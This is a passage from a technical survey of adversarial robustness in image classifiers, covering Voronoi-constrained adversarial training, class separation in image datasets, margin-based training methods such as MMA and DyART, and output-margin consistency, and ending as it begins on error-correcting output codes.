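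Suppose every cat image has a first coordinate of −1, every dog image has +1, and all the other coordinates are always zero. One classifier adds up all $d$ coordinates and predicts "dog" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative. It labels every image correctly, but its input margin is only $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.018 in 3,072. The nearest-neighbour boundary depends only on the first coordinate, so its margin is 1 in any number of dimensions.

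In a second paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) trained small networks to separate two concentric circles, then added more and more unused coordinates, which made the networks steadily less robust. Here the fragility comes from the number of directions off the surface, whereas the explanation based on volume attributes it to the dimension of the space itself. This account also doesn't rule out a robust classifier, because a class on a thin surface is an extreme case of a localised distribution.

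### How densely the examples must lie

To be robust against changes of length $\varepsilon$, a classifier must correctly label every point within $\varepsilon$ of a class's surface. These points form a tube around the surface, and the tube has all $d$ dimensions of the input space. Let $R$ be the shortest distance from any surface to the ideal halfway boundary between the surfaces. If $\varepsilon$ is less than $R$, the tubes of different classes don't touch, so a robust classifier exists.

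Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare two ways to learn one. The first is nearest-neighbour classification. The second is an idealised form of adversarial training, which guarantees the right label within a ball of radius $R$ around each training example and guarantees nothing elsewhere. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance from any point on a class's surface to the nearest training example of that class. Each method labels the whole tube correctly if

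- $\delta \le 2(R-\varepsilon)$, for nearest neighbours;
- $\delta \le R-\varepsilon$, for fixed balls.

A point in the tube is at most $\varepsilon$ from its own surface, so it is at most $\varepsilon+\delta$ from a training example of its own class. The surfaces of different classes are at least $2R$ apart, so the point is at least $2R-\varepsilon$ from any example of another class. The nearest-neighbour label is therefore right when $\varepsilon+\delta < 2R-\varepsilon$, which gives the first condition. The second condition requires the point to lie inside one of the balls, so $\varepsilon+\delta$ can be at most $R$.

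Halving the spacing between examples on a $k$-dimensional surface takes about $2^k$ times as many examples, so a factor of two in spacing makes a large difference when $k$ is large. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell worked out the exact requirements for two flat parallel surfaces and found that fixed balls need at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many examples as nearest neighbours. For 20-dimensional surfaces, that is at least 1,024 times as many.

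A nearest-neighbour classifier also needs a great many examples. Suppose $R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, and each class lies on a flat ten-dimensional sheet with sides of length 10. A regular grid that meets the nearest-neighbour condition has about $10^{12}$ examples per class. This number doesn't depend on $d$, but it grows exponentially with the dimension of the sheet.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also calculated how much of the tube the balls fill when both have the same radius. For a large two-dimensional sheet in $d$ dimensions, with examples on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet, the balls fill at most $\pi/d$ of the tube, or 3% in 100 dimensions and 0.1% in 3,072. The fraction is so small because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies close to its outer edge, where the balls narrow almost to nothing. Voronoi cells fill the entire space, so they leave no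 such gaps, and they stretch away from the surface when the examples are dense.

This figure makes fixed balls look worse than they are. On the same sheet, balls with 1.41 times the radius would cover the whole tube in any number of dimensions, and they can be used if the classes are far enough apart. A real network also doesn't behave arbitrarily outside the balls. In one experiment, two parallel two-dimensional planes lay 2 apart in a space with 500 further dimensions, and balls of radius 1 around the 450 training examples would have filled less than 1% of the tube. Ordinary adversarial training still reached 87% accuracy, averaged over a range of attack sizes, and adversarial training within Voronoi cells reached 92%.

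### Adversarial training inside the cells

Adversarial training normally looks for the most damaging change within a fixed distance of each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replace this limit with the image's Voronoi cell:

1. For each training image, find the ten nearest images in every other class.
2. Change the image in small steps that raise the network's loss.
3. Before each step, check whether the changed image would still be closer to its original than to any of the images found in step 1. If not, stop.
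4. Train the network to give the changed image the original label.

The developer doesn't have to choose a limit on how much an image can change, because the limit grows with the image's distance from other classes. Other images of the same class impose no limit, so the search may cross into their cells.

The method is approximate because the search stops at the first wall it reaches, although there may be a more damaging point elsewhere in the cell. Images close to a wall may also no longer look like their class, so the size of a cell isn't always a sensible perturbation size.

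On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared their network with one that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained on perturbations of up to 0.3 in the l-infinity norm. They attacked both networks with a one-step and a repeated gradient attack and recorded the lower accuracy for each. The two networks were almost equally accurate for perturbations of up to 0.3. At 0.4, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's network was 76.3% accurate, compared with 2.6% for Madry's.

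Much of this difference comes from the size of the training perturbations. Averaged over all attack sizes tested, accuracy was 0.67 for Madry's network and 0.81 for the new one. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell repeated Madry's method with a limit of 0.4 and 150 passes through the data, the resulting network reached 0.76. The larger limit alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the improvement, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on attacks smaller than 0.3.

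On CIFAR-10, the Voronoi method and Madry's both averaged 0.29. The Voronoi network was more accurate under large perturbations but less accurate on unchanged images.

All these accuracies are upper limits, measured with two standard attacks that are not tailored to the defence. The 76.3% is therefore provisional until it is confirmed with stronger, adaptive attacks.

### How far apart differently labelled images are

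A halfway boundary is useful only if images with different labels are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this in four standard collections. Two are MNIST and CIFAR-10. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine. The table gives l-infinity distances between the closest images with different labels:

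| Collection | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

There are a few exceptions. The SVHN training figure leaves out three of the 73,257 images, because one photograph appears twice with different labels and another is extremely noisy. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicate images with different labels and two very noisy images.

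A boundary can be farther than the attack limit from both images if the images are more than twice the limit apart, which is true in every row. The closest pair in CIFAR-10 differs by 54 brightness steps in at least one colour value, so a halfway boundary would be 27 steps from each image. Normally trained networks fail on practically every CIFAR-10 image at a limit of eight steps. On MNIST, the Voronoi experiment's attack limit of 0.4 is too large for full robustness, because the closest training pair is only 0.737 apart, which is less than twice the limit (0.8).

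Yang and colleagues proved that if any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust to changes shorter than $r$. This classifier is nearest-neighbour classification with every possible image of each class as an example. For a picture of a cat, the distance $a$ to the nearest cat example is 0 and the distance $b$ to the nearest example of another class is at least $2r$, so the safe distance $(b-a)/2$ is at least $r$. Pal and colleagues later relied on the same kind of separation.

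Yang and colleagues conclude that robust networks lose accuracy because of current training methods, not because of a property of the images. That conclusion follows only if their finding extends from the sample to all possible images, and if there is a way to learn the classifier they show to exist.

### Separated samples can come from identical classes

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured collections of images rather than the full distributions the images came from. They argue that the test images address this limitation, because near-identical images with different labels must be rare if none appears in a test set.

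In thousands of dimensions, however, samples are far apart even when both classes have the same distribution. Suppose 50,000 images of random static in the CIFAR-10 format are each labelled by a coin toss. The closest pair with different labels would be about 0.92 apart in the l-infinity norm, more than four times the CIFAR-10 distance. New test images would be just as far from the training images, yet no classifier could label them better than chance.

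The measurements therefore show that an accurate and robust classifier exists for the images in these collections, but they are little evidence that one exists for new images. Prach and Lampert (2024) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that human vision is better evidence, because small changes to an image rarely fool people.

### A robust classifier can exist but be impossible to learn

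Prach and Lampert constructed a family of tasks in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfectly robust one exists, but no algorithm can learn the robust one from the available data. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 dimensions. The first 22 coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the $2^{22}$ (about 4.2 million) combinations. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign gives the label.

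A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right on unaltered inputs, but a tiny change can make it wrong. Rounding the first 22 coordinates to +1 or −1 and applying the rule is equally accurate, and no change of length less than 1 affects the result. To learn this rule, though, an algorithm needs examples of the combinations of signs, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Once an attacker has set the last coordinate to zero, the algorithm has no information about the labels of the other combinations, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is at most 50.6%.

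In this task, inputs with different labels are always at least 2 apart, so the task satisfies Yang and colleagues' condition for the whole distribution. Even so, no algorithm can learn the robust classifier without an enormous training set.

Prach and Lampert also proved that if a classifier with margin $\delta$ in the l-infinity norm exists, nearest-neighbour classification reaches 99% robust accuracy at a limit of $\delta/2$, given at least $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ training examples. With $\delta$ set to half the CIFAR-10 distance, that is $37 \times 10^{3072}$ images. This is a worst-case figure, and data on a low-dimensional surface would need far fewer.

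Real photographs have some of the same structure as the artificial task. Prach and Lampert sorted the directions in image space by how much CIFAR-10 images vary along them, then removed the 512 with the most variation. Only about 2% of the variance remained, but a normally trained network was still about 85% accurate. Normally trained networks can therefore use features so faint that a small change to the image erases them.

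The 16 directions with the most variation account for about 72% of the variance. A network restricted to these directions learned at least 99% of the training images but classified only about 43% of test images correctly. The same directions also dominate the distance between two pictures, which may help explain why nearest-neighbour classification of raw pixels mislabels most CIFAR-10 test images.

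Robust networks also show a large gap in accuracy between training and test images. When Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, it was 93% accurate on training images under a ten-step attack with a limit of 0.031, but only 44% accurate on test images. Training can thus produce a robust boundary for the training set, and the difficulty is making it robust for new images. Adding dropout to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, reduced the gap from 43 to 26 percentage points, but raised test accuracy under attack only from 48.6% to 52.3%.

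More training data also improves robustness. Prach and Lampert trained networks whose design provides a robustness certificate on different fractions of CIFAR-10, keeping total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set raised the share of test images with a certified l2 radius of 0.14 by about five percentage points.

### How far the boundary moves when classes overlap

If an empty gap wider than $2\varepsilon$ separates the classes, placing the boundary in the middle of the gap does not reduce accuracy. When the classes overlap, the most accurate boundary and the most robust one can differ. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves a limit on the distance between them.

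They compare two classifiers for a task with two classes. The ideal classifier gives each point the label that is more probable there. The robust classifier, chosen from all possible classifiers, makes the fewest errors when an attacker can move each input by up to $\varepsilon$. Within any bounded part of the input space, no point in one classifier's region for a class is farther from the other's region for that class than

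- a constant times $\varepsilon$, if the ideal boundary is smooth;
- a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, if the ideal boundary has corners.

The theorem requires the densities of the two classes to be continuous and to change at a limited rate near the ideal boundary. The difference between the densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary. At every point, at least one class must have positive density, so the theorem doesn't cover classes with an empty gap between them.

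For a flat boundary, one can find the shift by hand. The robust boundary lies where the density of the first class, a distance $\varepsilon$ back on its own side, equals the density of the second class a distance $\varepsilon$ ahead. Suppose that across the ideal boundary the first density falls with slope $s$ and the second rises with slope $t$. Solving for the position gives a shift of

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s-t}{s+t}$$

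towards the second class. With equal slopes the boundary stays where it is, and if $s$ is three times $t$ it moves by $\varepsilon/2$.

Corners allow a larger shift because rounding them off shortens the boundary. Rounding a corner in two dimensions over a length $r$ reduces the errors under attack by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon r$, since an attacker can exploit a layer of width $\varepsilon$ along the boundary. It also mislabels an area of about $r^2$, where the densities differ by about $r$, which adds about $r^3$ to the error. The two effects balance when $r$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Morris and colleagues offer this as an informal argument that the second limit can't be improved.

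Both results give upper limits on how far the boundary can move, so it may move less. They greatly improve on an earlier limit proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which hardly shrinks with $\varepsilon$ in high dimensions. But their constants still depend on the dimension. For smooth boundaries, Morris and colleagues' constant grows in proportion to $d$ when the other properties of the task stay fixed, so the limit may be too loose to be informative for images with thousands of dimensions.

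They also proved a version for finite training sets, under the stronger condition that both densities stay above a positive minimum throughout a bounded region. For a smooth boundary, this version needs more than about $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ examples, which is $10^{20}$ examples for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in only ten dimensions.

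## Training a network to enlarge its input margins

Adversarial training inside Voronoi cells adapts the size of each perturbation to the example's distance from other classes. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proposed Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, which instead repeatedly estimates each example's input margin and perturbs the example by exactly that distance. The method relies on a proof that lowering the loss at the nearest point of the boundary moves the boundary away from the example.

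### Why the margin grows

Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights. Let $L(\delta,\theta)$ be the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit after a change $\delta$ to the image. $L$ is negative where the label is right and zero on the boundary, so the input margin is

$$d(\theta) = \min \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad L(\delta,\theta) \ge 0$$

Call the shortest such change $\delta^*$. The margin is hard to increase directly because it is the result of a search, and the boundary in that search moves whenever the weights change. For the l2 norm, the argument goes as follows:

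1. Before a training step, the loss at $\delta^*$ is zero.
2. Suppose a small step lowers the loss at this point by $\Delta$. The point now lies inside the correct region.
3. The shortest change meets the boundary at a right angle, so the loss rises along it at the full rate $\lVert\nabla_\delta L\rVert_2$.
4. To reach the new boundary, one must go farther by $\Delta$ divided by this rate.

In symbols,

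$$\nabla_\theta\, d = -\,\frac{1}{\lVert\nabla_\delta L(\delta^*,\theta)\rVert_2}\;\nabla_\theta L(\delta^*,\theta)$$

The change of weights that enlarges the margin fastest is therefore the one that lowers the loss fastest at $\delta^*$. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the derivation requires it.)

This holds for the linear classifier for cats and dogs. Its weight vector has length 0.554, and a picture with an output margin of 0.3 has an input margin of 0.54. Raising the constant $b$ by 0.1 lowers the loss at the boundary point by 0.1, so the input margin should grow by 0.1 / 0.554, or 0.18. Calculating the new margin directly gives 0.4 / 0.554 = 0.72, which is an increase of 0.18. Multiplying every logit by ten lowers the loss at the picture but leaves it at zero on the boundary, so the formula correctly predicts no change in the input margin.

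The formula requires a single nearest boundary point and a loss that is smooth around it. For ReLU networks, which have corners, Ding and colleagues prove only that some change of weights lowers the loss at $\delta^*$ and thereby enlarges the margin. Both results apply to small steps and one image at a time. After a large step, a different part of the boundary may be nearest, and a step that helps one image may harm another.

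### What a fixed limit does instead

Ding and colleagues proved that the effect of adversarial training with a fixed limit $\varepsilon$ depends on the image's current margin $d$:

- If $\varepsilon$ equals $d$, a successful step can't shrink the margin, and this is the case that MMA aims for.
- If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $d$, training raises a lower limit on the margin.
- If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $d$, training raises only an upper limit on the margin, and the boundary itself may come closer.

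As an example of the last case, suppose the loss at distance $t$ from an image is $t - 1$, so the margin is 1. At the training distance $\varepsilon = 2$, the loss is 1. If a training step changes the loss to $0.4t - 0.2$, the loss at distance 2 falls to 0.6, but the loss now reaches zero at $t = 0.5$, so the margin has halved.

At the start of training nearly all margins are close to zero, so a large fixed limit exceeds all of them. This suggests starting with a small limit and raising it gradually, which Ding and colleagues also tested.

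### The algorithm

The highest wrong logit can switch abruptly from one class to another, which made training unstable. Ding and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute,

$$L_{\text{soft}} = \log \sum_{j\ne y} e^{f_j} - f_y$$

where $f_y$ is the correct logit and the $f_j$ are the others. This loss is zero where the network gives the correct class a probability of exactly one half. A class with more than half of the probability always has the highest score, so the distance to this "soft boundary" is a lower limit on the margin. The gradient of $L_{\text{soft}}$ also points in the same direction as that of cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, so MMA can use cross-entropy to adjust the weights.

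For each batch of training images, the program does the following:

1. It separates the images that the network labels correctly from those it mislabels.
2. For each correctly labelled image, it runs a gradient attack whose length is the margin it found for that image last time.
3. It keeps the direction of the resulting change and adjusts the length by repeated halving until $L_{\text{soft}}$ is zero. This length is the new estimate of the margin.
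4. If the estimate is below a cap, $d_{\max}$, it adds the image at this boundary point to the batch.
5. It adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the mislabelled images, the correctly labelled images (with weight 1/3) and the boundary points (with weight 2/3).

The cap stops training from further enlarging the margins of images that are already far from the boundary. An image the network misclassifies has no margin to enlarge, so the program trains on the unperturbed image until the network classifies it correctly.

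The extra loss term for unperturbed, correctly classified images helps the attack in step 2. Without it, the loss became so flat around the images that the attack found poor directions. Transfer attacks, which use perturbations made against other networks, provided evidence of this. One CIFAR-10 network trained without the term was 53.7% accurate under direct attacks at 8/255, but 46.3% accurate once Ding and colleagues added transfer attacks. With the term, accuracy fell from 50.2% to 47.2%.

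### Results on digits and photographs

Ding and colleagues trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with a range of fixed limits and caps. They counted an image as robust only if all 320 direct and transfer attacks failed. The limits and caps below are in brightness steps, and the last column averages accuracy over unchanged images and eight attack limits from 4 to 32.

| Training | Unchanged images | Limit 4 | Limit 8 | Limit 16 | Limit 24 | Average |
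|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, 8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% | 27.3% |
| Fixed limit, 16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% | 28.3% |
| Fixed limit, 24 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Limit raised gradually to 24 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% | 26.5% |
| MMA, cap 12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 26.9% |
| MMA, cap 32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% | 29.4% |
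| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 30.5% |

The network trained at a fixed limit of 24 did little better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. Raising the limit gradually solved this problem, as the theory predicts. MMA was much less sensitive to its setting. Raising its cap from 12 to 32 lowered accuracy on unchanged images by only four percentage points, whereas doubling the fixed limit from 8 to 16 lowered it by 16. At the usual test limit of 8, however, MMA was less than one point ahead of ordinary adversarial training and almost six points behind TRADES.

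A separate test used l2 distances. For each of 1,000 test images, an attack searched for the smallest change that fooled the network. Images that the network already mislabelled counted as a distance of zero.

| Collection | Training | Unchanged images | Mean distance | Distance exceeded by 75% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 99.0% | 1.57 | 1.19 |
| MNIST | Fixed limit, 2.0 | 98.6% | 2.32 | 1.85 |
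| MNIST | Fixed limit, 4.0 | 91.8% | 2.53 | 1.38 |
| MNIST | MMA, cap 4.0 | 98.5% | 2.67 | 1.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 95.1% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed limit, 1.0 | 83.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed limit, 2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | MMA, cap 1.0 | 88.4% | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | MMA, cap 2.0 | 84.2% | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | MMA, cap 3.0 | 81.2% | 1.09 | 0.21 |

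On MNIST, MMA achieved a larger mean distance than any fixed limit without losing much accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a well-chosen fixed limit did as well. (The MNIST advantage is also specific to the l2 norm. For l-infinity changes, raising a fixed limit gradually to 0.45 gave 87.3% accuracy at a limit of 0.4, compared with 85.2% for MMA.)

Ding and colleagues argue that MMA keeps working to enlarge the margins of difficult images, while fixed-limit training does not. They tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images and found that 37.8% still had margins below 0.05 after training with a fixed limit of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA with a cap of 3.0. But these two networks mislabel about 35% and 18% of test images, so much of the difference may be due to the first network's higher error rate. The last column of the table is also evidence against the argument, because the distance that 75% of images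 exceed falls from 0.32 to 0.21 as the cap on CIFAR-10 rises from 1.0 to 3.0, even though the mean distance grows. The larger cap mainly helps images that already had fairly large margins.

Later tests lowered the estimate of MMA's robustness. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) lists an MMA network with the same design and the same 84.36% accuracy on unchanged images as the one with a cap of 32. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, its accuracy at 8/255 is 41.4%, down from 47.2% in the original tests. This drop is several times larger than MMA's original lead over ordinary adversarial training, while the figure for TRADES barely differs between the two studies (52.9% and 53.1%). Ding and colleagues had ruled out gradient masking because a gradient-free attack on 100 images found nothing that their gradient attack had missed, but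 the drop under AutoAttack suggests that this check was too weak.

### Estimating the margin without an attack

To avoid the cost of attacking every training image, Elsayed and colleagues put their linear estimate of the distance directly into the loss. For an image with correct class $y$ and a wrong class $i$, the penalty is

$$\max\left\{0,\; \gamma - \frac{f_y - f_i}{\lVert\nabla f_y - \nabla f_i\rVert_q}\right\}$$

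where $\gamma$ is the margin the developer wants and the gradients are with respect to the image. For l-infinity distances, the norm in the denominator is the sum of absolute values. A correctly labelled image incurs a penalty equal to the shortfall in its estimated margin. For a mislabelled image the fraction is negative, so the penalty is the distance back to the boundary plus $\gamma$. The total loss adds up the penalties for the different wrong classes or takes the largest.

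Elsayed and colleagues can apply the same penalty to the outputs of hidden layers, which they report worked better than using the input alone. Training took 20% to 60% longer than normal, a much smaller increase than adversarial training requires. They report that their networks outperformed common baselines under attack by up to 21% on MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet.

To save computation, the training method treats the denominator as a constant when adjusting the weights. This shortcut made little difference to accuracy on MNIST, but it weakens the link between the estimated margin and the actual distance to the boundary. Multiplying every logit by ten normally leaves the fraction unchanged, because the numerator and the denominator both grow tenfold. With the denominator held constant, however, larger logits increase the estimated margin, so training can push the network towards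 higher scores without moving the boundary.

### Following the boundary as it moves

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured whether adversarial training really moves the boundary away from vulnerable images. They define the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate at which that image's margin changes during training. If $\varphi$ is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, $\hat{x}$ the nearest boundary point and $\theta'$ the current rate of change of the weights, the speed is

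$$s = \frac{\nabla_\theta\,\varphi(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta'}{\lVert\nabla_x\,\varphi(\hat{x})\rVert_q}$$

This is the same relation as in MMA, extended to other norms, including l-infinity. A positive speed means that the boundary is moving away.

Xu and colleagues took two ResNet-18 networks partly trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and the other adversarially, and gave each network one more step of adversarial training on a batch of images. Of the images with margins below 8/255, 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other were closer to the boundary after the step, even though the step was computed from those same images. They call this "conflicting dynamics". They measured only one step per network, so the result doesn't show how many images have smaller margins when training ends.

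Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), gives each correctly labelled image with margin $R$ below a threshold a cost of

$$h(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha R}$$

and ignores images above the threshold. The cost falls more steeply at small margins, so the optimiser gains more by enlarging a small margin than a large one. DyART also computes the gradient of the margin itself, including the division by the slope at the boundary. MMA omits this division, so it pushes each image's boundary in the right direction but doesn't weight the images by how much their margins will grow.

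DyART uses a soft boundary like MMA's to reduce the computation needed to find the nearest boundary point. Increasing its parameter $\beta$ brings the soft boundary closer to the true one. MMA's version corresponds to $\beta = 1$, and with ten classes its score gap can differ from the true gap by up to 2.2 logits. With DyART's usual $\beta = 5$, the difference is at most 0.44 logits.

$\alpha$ controls how much more weight the loss gives to images with smaller margins. The usual CIFAR-10 settings are $\alpha = 3$ and a threshold of 16/255. If margins are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, an image on the boundary gets a weight of 1 and an image at the threshold gets $e^{-0.19}$, or 0.83. The weights then differ only slightly, and the cut-off at the threshold matters more than the exponential curve.

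### Reweighting by a poor estimate of distance

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2021, also concentrates on vulnerable images. It keeps the usual adversarial training attack and gives more weight to images that seem close to the boundary. It measures closeness by the number of attack steps needed to change the label.

Xu and colleagues criticise this measure, citing later work which found that it is likely to give a wrong estimate of an image's robustness. A vulnerable image can survive many steps if the attack doesn't move towards the nearest part of the boundary. Gradient masking makes the problem worse, because it can cause GAIRAT to class a vulnerable image as safe and give it less weight. An evaluation that uses a similar attack would also count the image as safe.

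Some other reweighting methods use the output margin, which isn't a safe substitute either.

### Which parts of the complex method matter

DyART differs from Elsayed and colleagues' simpler method in several ways. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) added DyART's components to the simpler method to see which ones improve robustness. They trained VGG-16, a fairly small image network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They applied the margin loss only to the input and only against the highest-scoring wrong class.

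The components they tested were:

- a "burn-in", which is a period of normal training before the margin loss begins;
- the exponential cost;
- FAB, an iterative search for the nearest boundary point, in place of the linear estimate;
- the soft boundary.

For each variant, the table gives the network that did best under APGD-CE, a strong gradient attack designed to raise the cross-entropy. AutoAttack includes APGD-CE and three other attacks. All attacks had a perturbation limit of 8/255.

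| Training | Unchanged images | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, margin weight 25 | 85.2% | 26.8% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, margin weight 1,000 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| With FAB | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| With FAB and soft boundary | 85.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
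| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

One variant of the simple method was 49.3% accurate under APGD-CE, well ahead of DyART. Under AutoAttack, it classified about one image in 800 correctly, while DyART's accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points lower than under APGD-CE.

The shortcut in the linear loss may explain the collapse. If training pushes the logits up without moving the boundary, the network becomes extremely confident, which can prevent attacks that follow the cross-entropy gradient from finding the boundary. The effect should be strongest when the margin loss has the most weight, which is what the table shows. Brooks and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

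Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential cost both help, that a more accurate estimate of the margin doesn't necessarily help, and that an accurate gradient of the margin helps greatly. The first two conclusions rest on accuracies that AutoAttack reduced to practically zero. The exponential cost helped only when the weight rose from the original 25 to 1,000, and Brooks and colleagues didn't try 1,000 with the original cost.

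The conclusion about the gradient is plausible because DyART was the only method that resisted AutoAttack. But the experiment doesn't isolate the gradient's effect, because the closest variant, with FAB and the soft boundary, also lacked DyART's burn-in, exponential cost and high margin weight. DyART also wasn't reliably robust. The version chosen for its accuracy on unchanged images scored 84.9% on those but only 0.01% under AutoAttack.

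### When the output margin reveals the input margin

The score gap, or output margin, is a poor target for training, but in a network that is already robust it can help identify vulnerable images. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if ranking inputs by output margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. In such a network, a small output margin indicates a vulnerable image, and computing it takes only a single pass through the network.

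They proved that this property is necessary and sufficient for detecting vulnerable images with a threshold on the output margin. An image counts as vulnerable if its input margin is at most $\varepsilon$. In a margin-consistent network, the vulnerable image with the largest input margin also has the largest output margin of any vulnerable image, and this output margin serves as the threshold. Conversely, suppose image A is farther from the boundary than image B but has a smaller output margin. Then for some $\varepsilon$, only B is vulnerable, but every output threshold that flags B also flags A.

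To test real networks, Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB to estimate the input margins of 10,000 test images. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of image pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

For 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.82, so the rankings agreed on 84% to 91% of pairs. The two exceptions were the MMA network, at 0.28, and the DyART network, at 0.43. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the vulnerable images at 8/255, these two networks wrongly flagged about 83% of the robust images, while the other 17 wrongly flagged 13% to 33%. For 13 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, $\tau$ was between 0.74 and 0.85.

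The output margin fails to track the input margin in the two networks whose training aimed directly at the input margin. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when a network's internal representation preserves distances near the boundary up to a constant factor, but they don't explain these exceptions. One possible reason is that both methods adjust the network mainly at each image's own boundary point, where the score gap is zero by definition, so they don't force the gap at the image itself to grow in proportion to its distance from the boundary. A limit on the slope can turn an output margin into a guaranteed minimum distance, but it doesn't guarantee consistency either.

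The two networks still contained some information about distance. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the input margin from the last hidden layer, using 5,000 images with estimated margins. This raised $\tau$ to 0.57 for MMA and 0.62 for DyART, and reduced the false alarms to 51% and 33%.

In margin-consistent networks, attacking 500 images was enough to set a threshold and estimate the robust accuracy on all 10,000 fairly closely. The method can't replace a certificate, because the input margins come from an attack. Another limitation is that Ngnawé and colleagues tested ordinary images, whereas an attacker might be able to design inputs with a misleadingly large output margin.

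### Margin losses among the most robust networks

Most of the networks in that study came from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks defences by accuracy under AutoAttack. The best of the 19 on CIFAR-10 was 67.7% accurate at 8/255 and 92.2% on unchanged images. Cui and colleagues trained it with a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A network by Wang and colleagues, who used images from diffusion models to improve adversarial training, came second with 67.3% at 8/255.

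The DyART network was third in robust accuracy, with 63.9%, but had the highest accuracy on unchanged images, at 93.7%. All three networks have the same architecture, so network size doesn't explain the gap. Xu and colleagues also trained DyART with ten million generated images and averaged its weights over the course of training, so its result didn't depend on the margin loss alone. Brooks and colleagues trained a smaller DyART network without either addition, and it reached only about half the robust accuracy.

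These figures are from 2024, so the current record may be higher. In that comparison, training with an explicit margin loss gave competitive results, but the two most robust networks came from other changes to the loss and the training data. The best CIFAR-100 network in the study, also by Cui and colleagues, was only 39.2% accurate under the same attack limit.

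## Spacing the classes apart in output space with error-correcting codes

Margin losses are designed to move the boundary away from each training image. *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) changes the network's outputs instead and uses no adversarial training. It uses error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send messages over noisy lines. Such a code gives each message a string of bits that differs from the others in enough places that the receiver can recover the message even if some bits arrive wrong. In the classifier, the messages are the classes and the noise is the attacker's change to the image.

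### Why softmax is almost always certain

Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with the softmax rule:

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the two logits, and the network is less than 90% certain only if the gap is below 2.2. On a plane with one axis for each logit, the points where this happens form a strip of fixed width along the diagonal. The strip covers 21% of the square if the logits range from −10 to 10, but 2% if they range from −100 to 100. With more classes, the uncertain zone between any two of them is a thin sheet where their logits are nearly equal.

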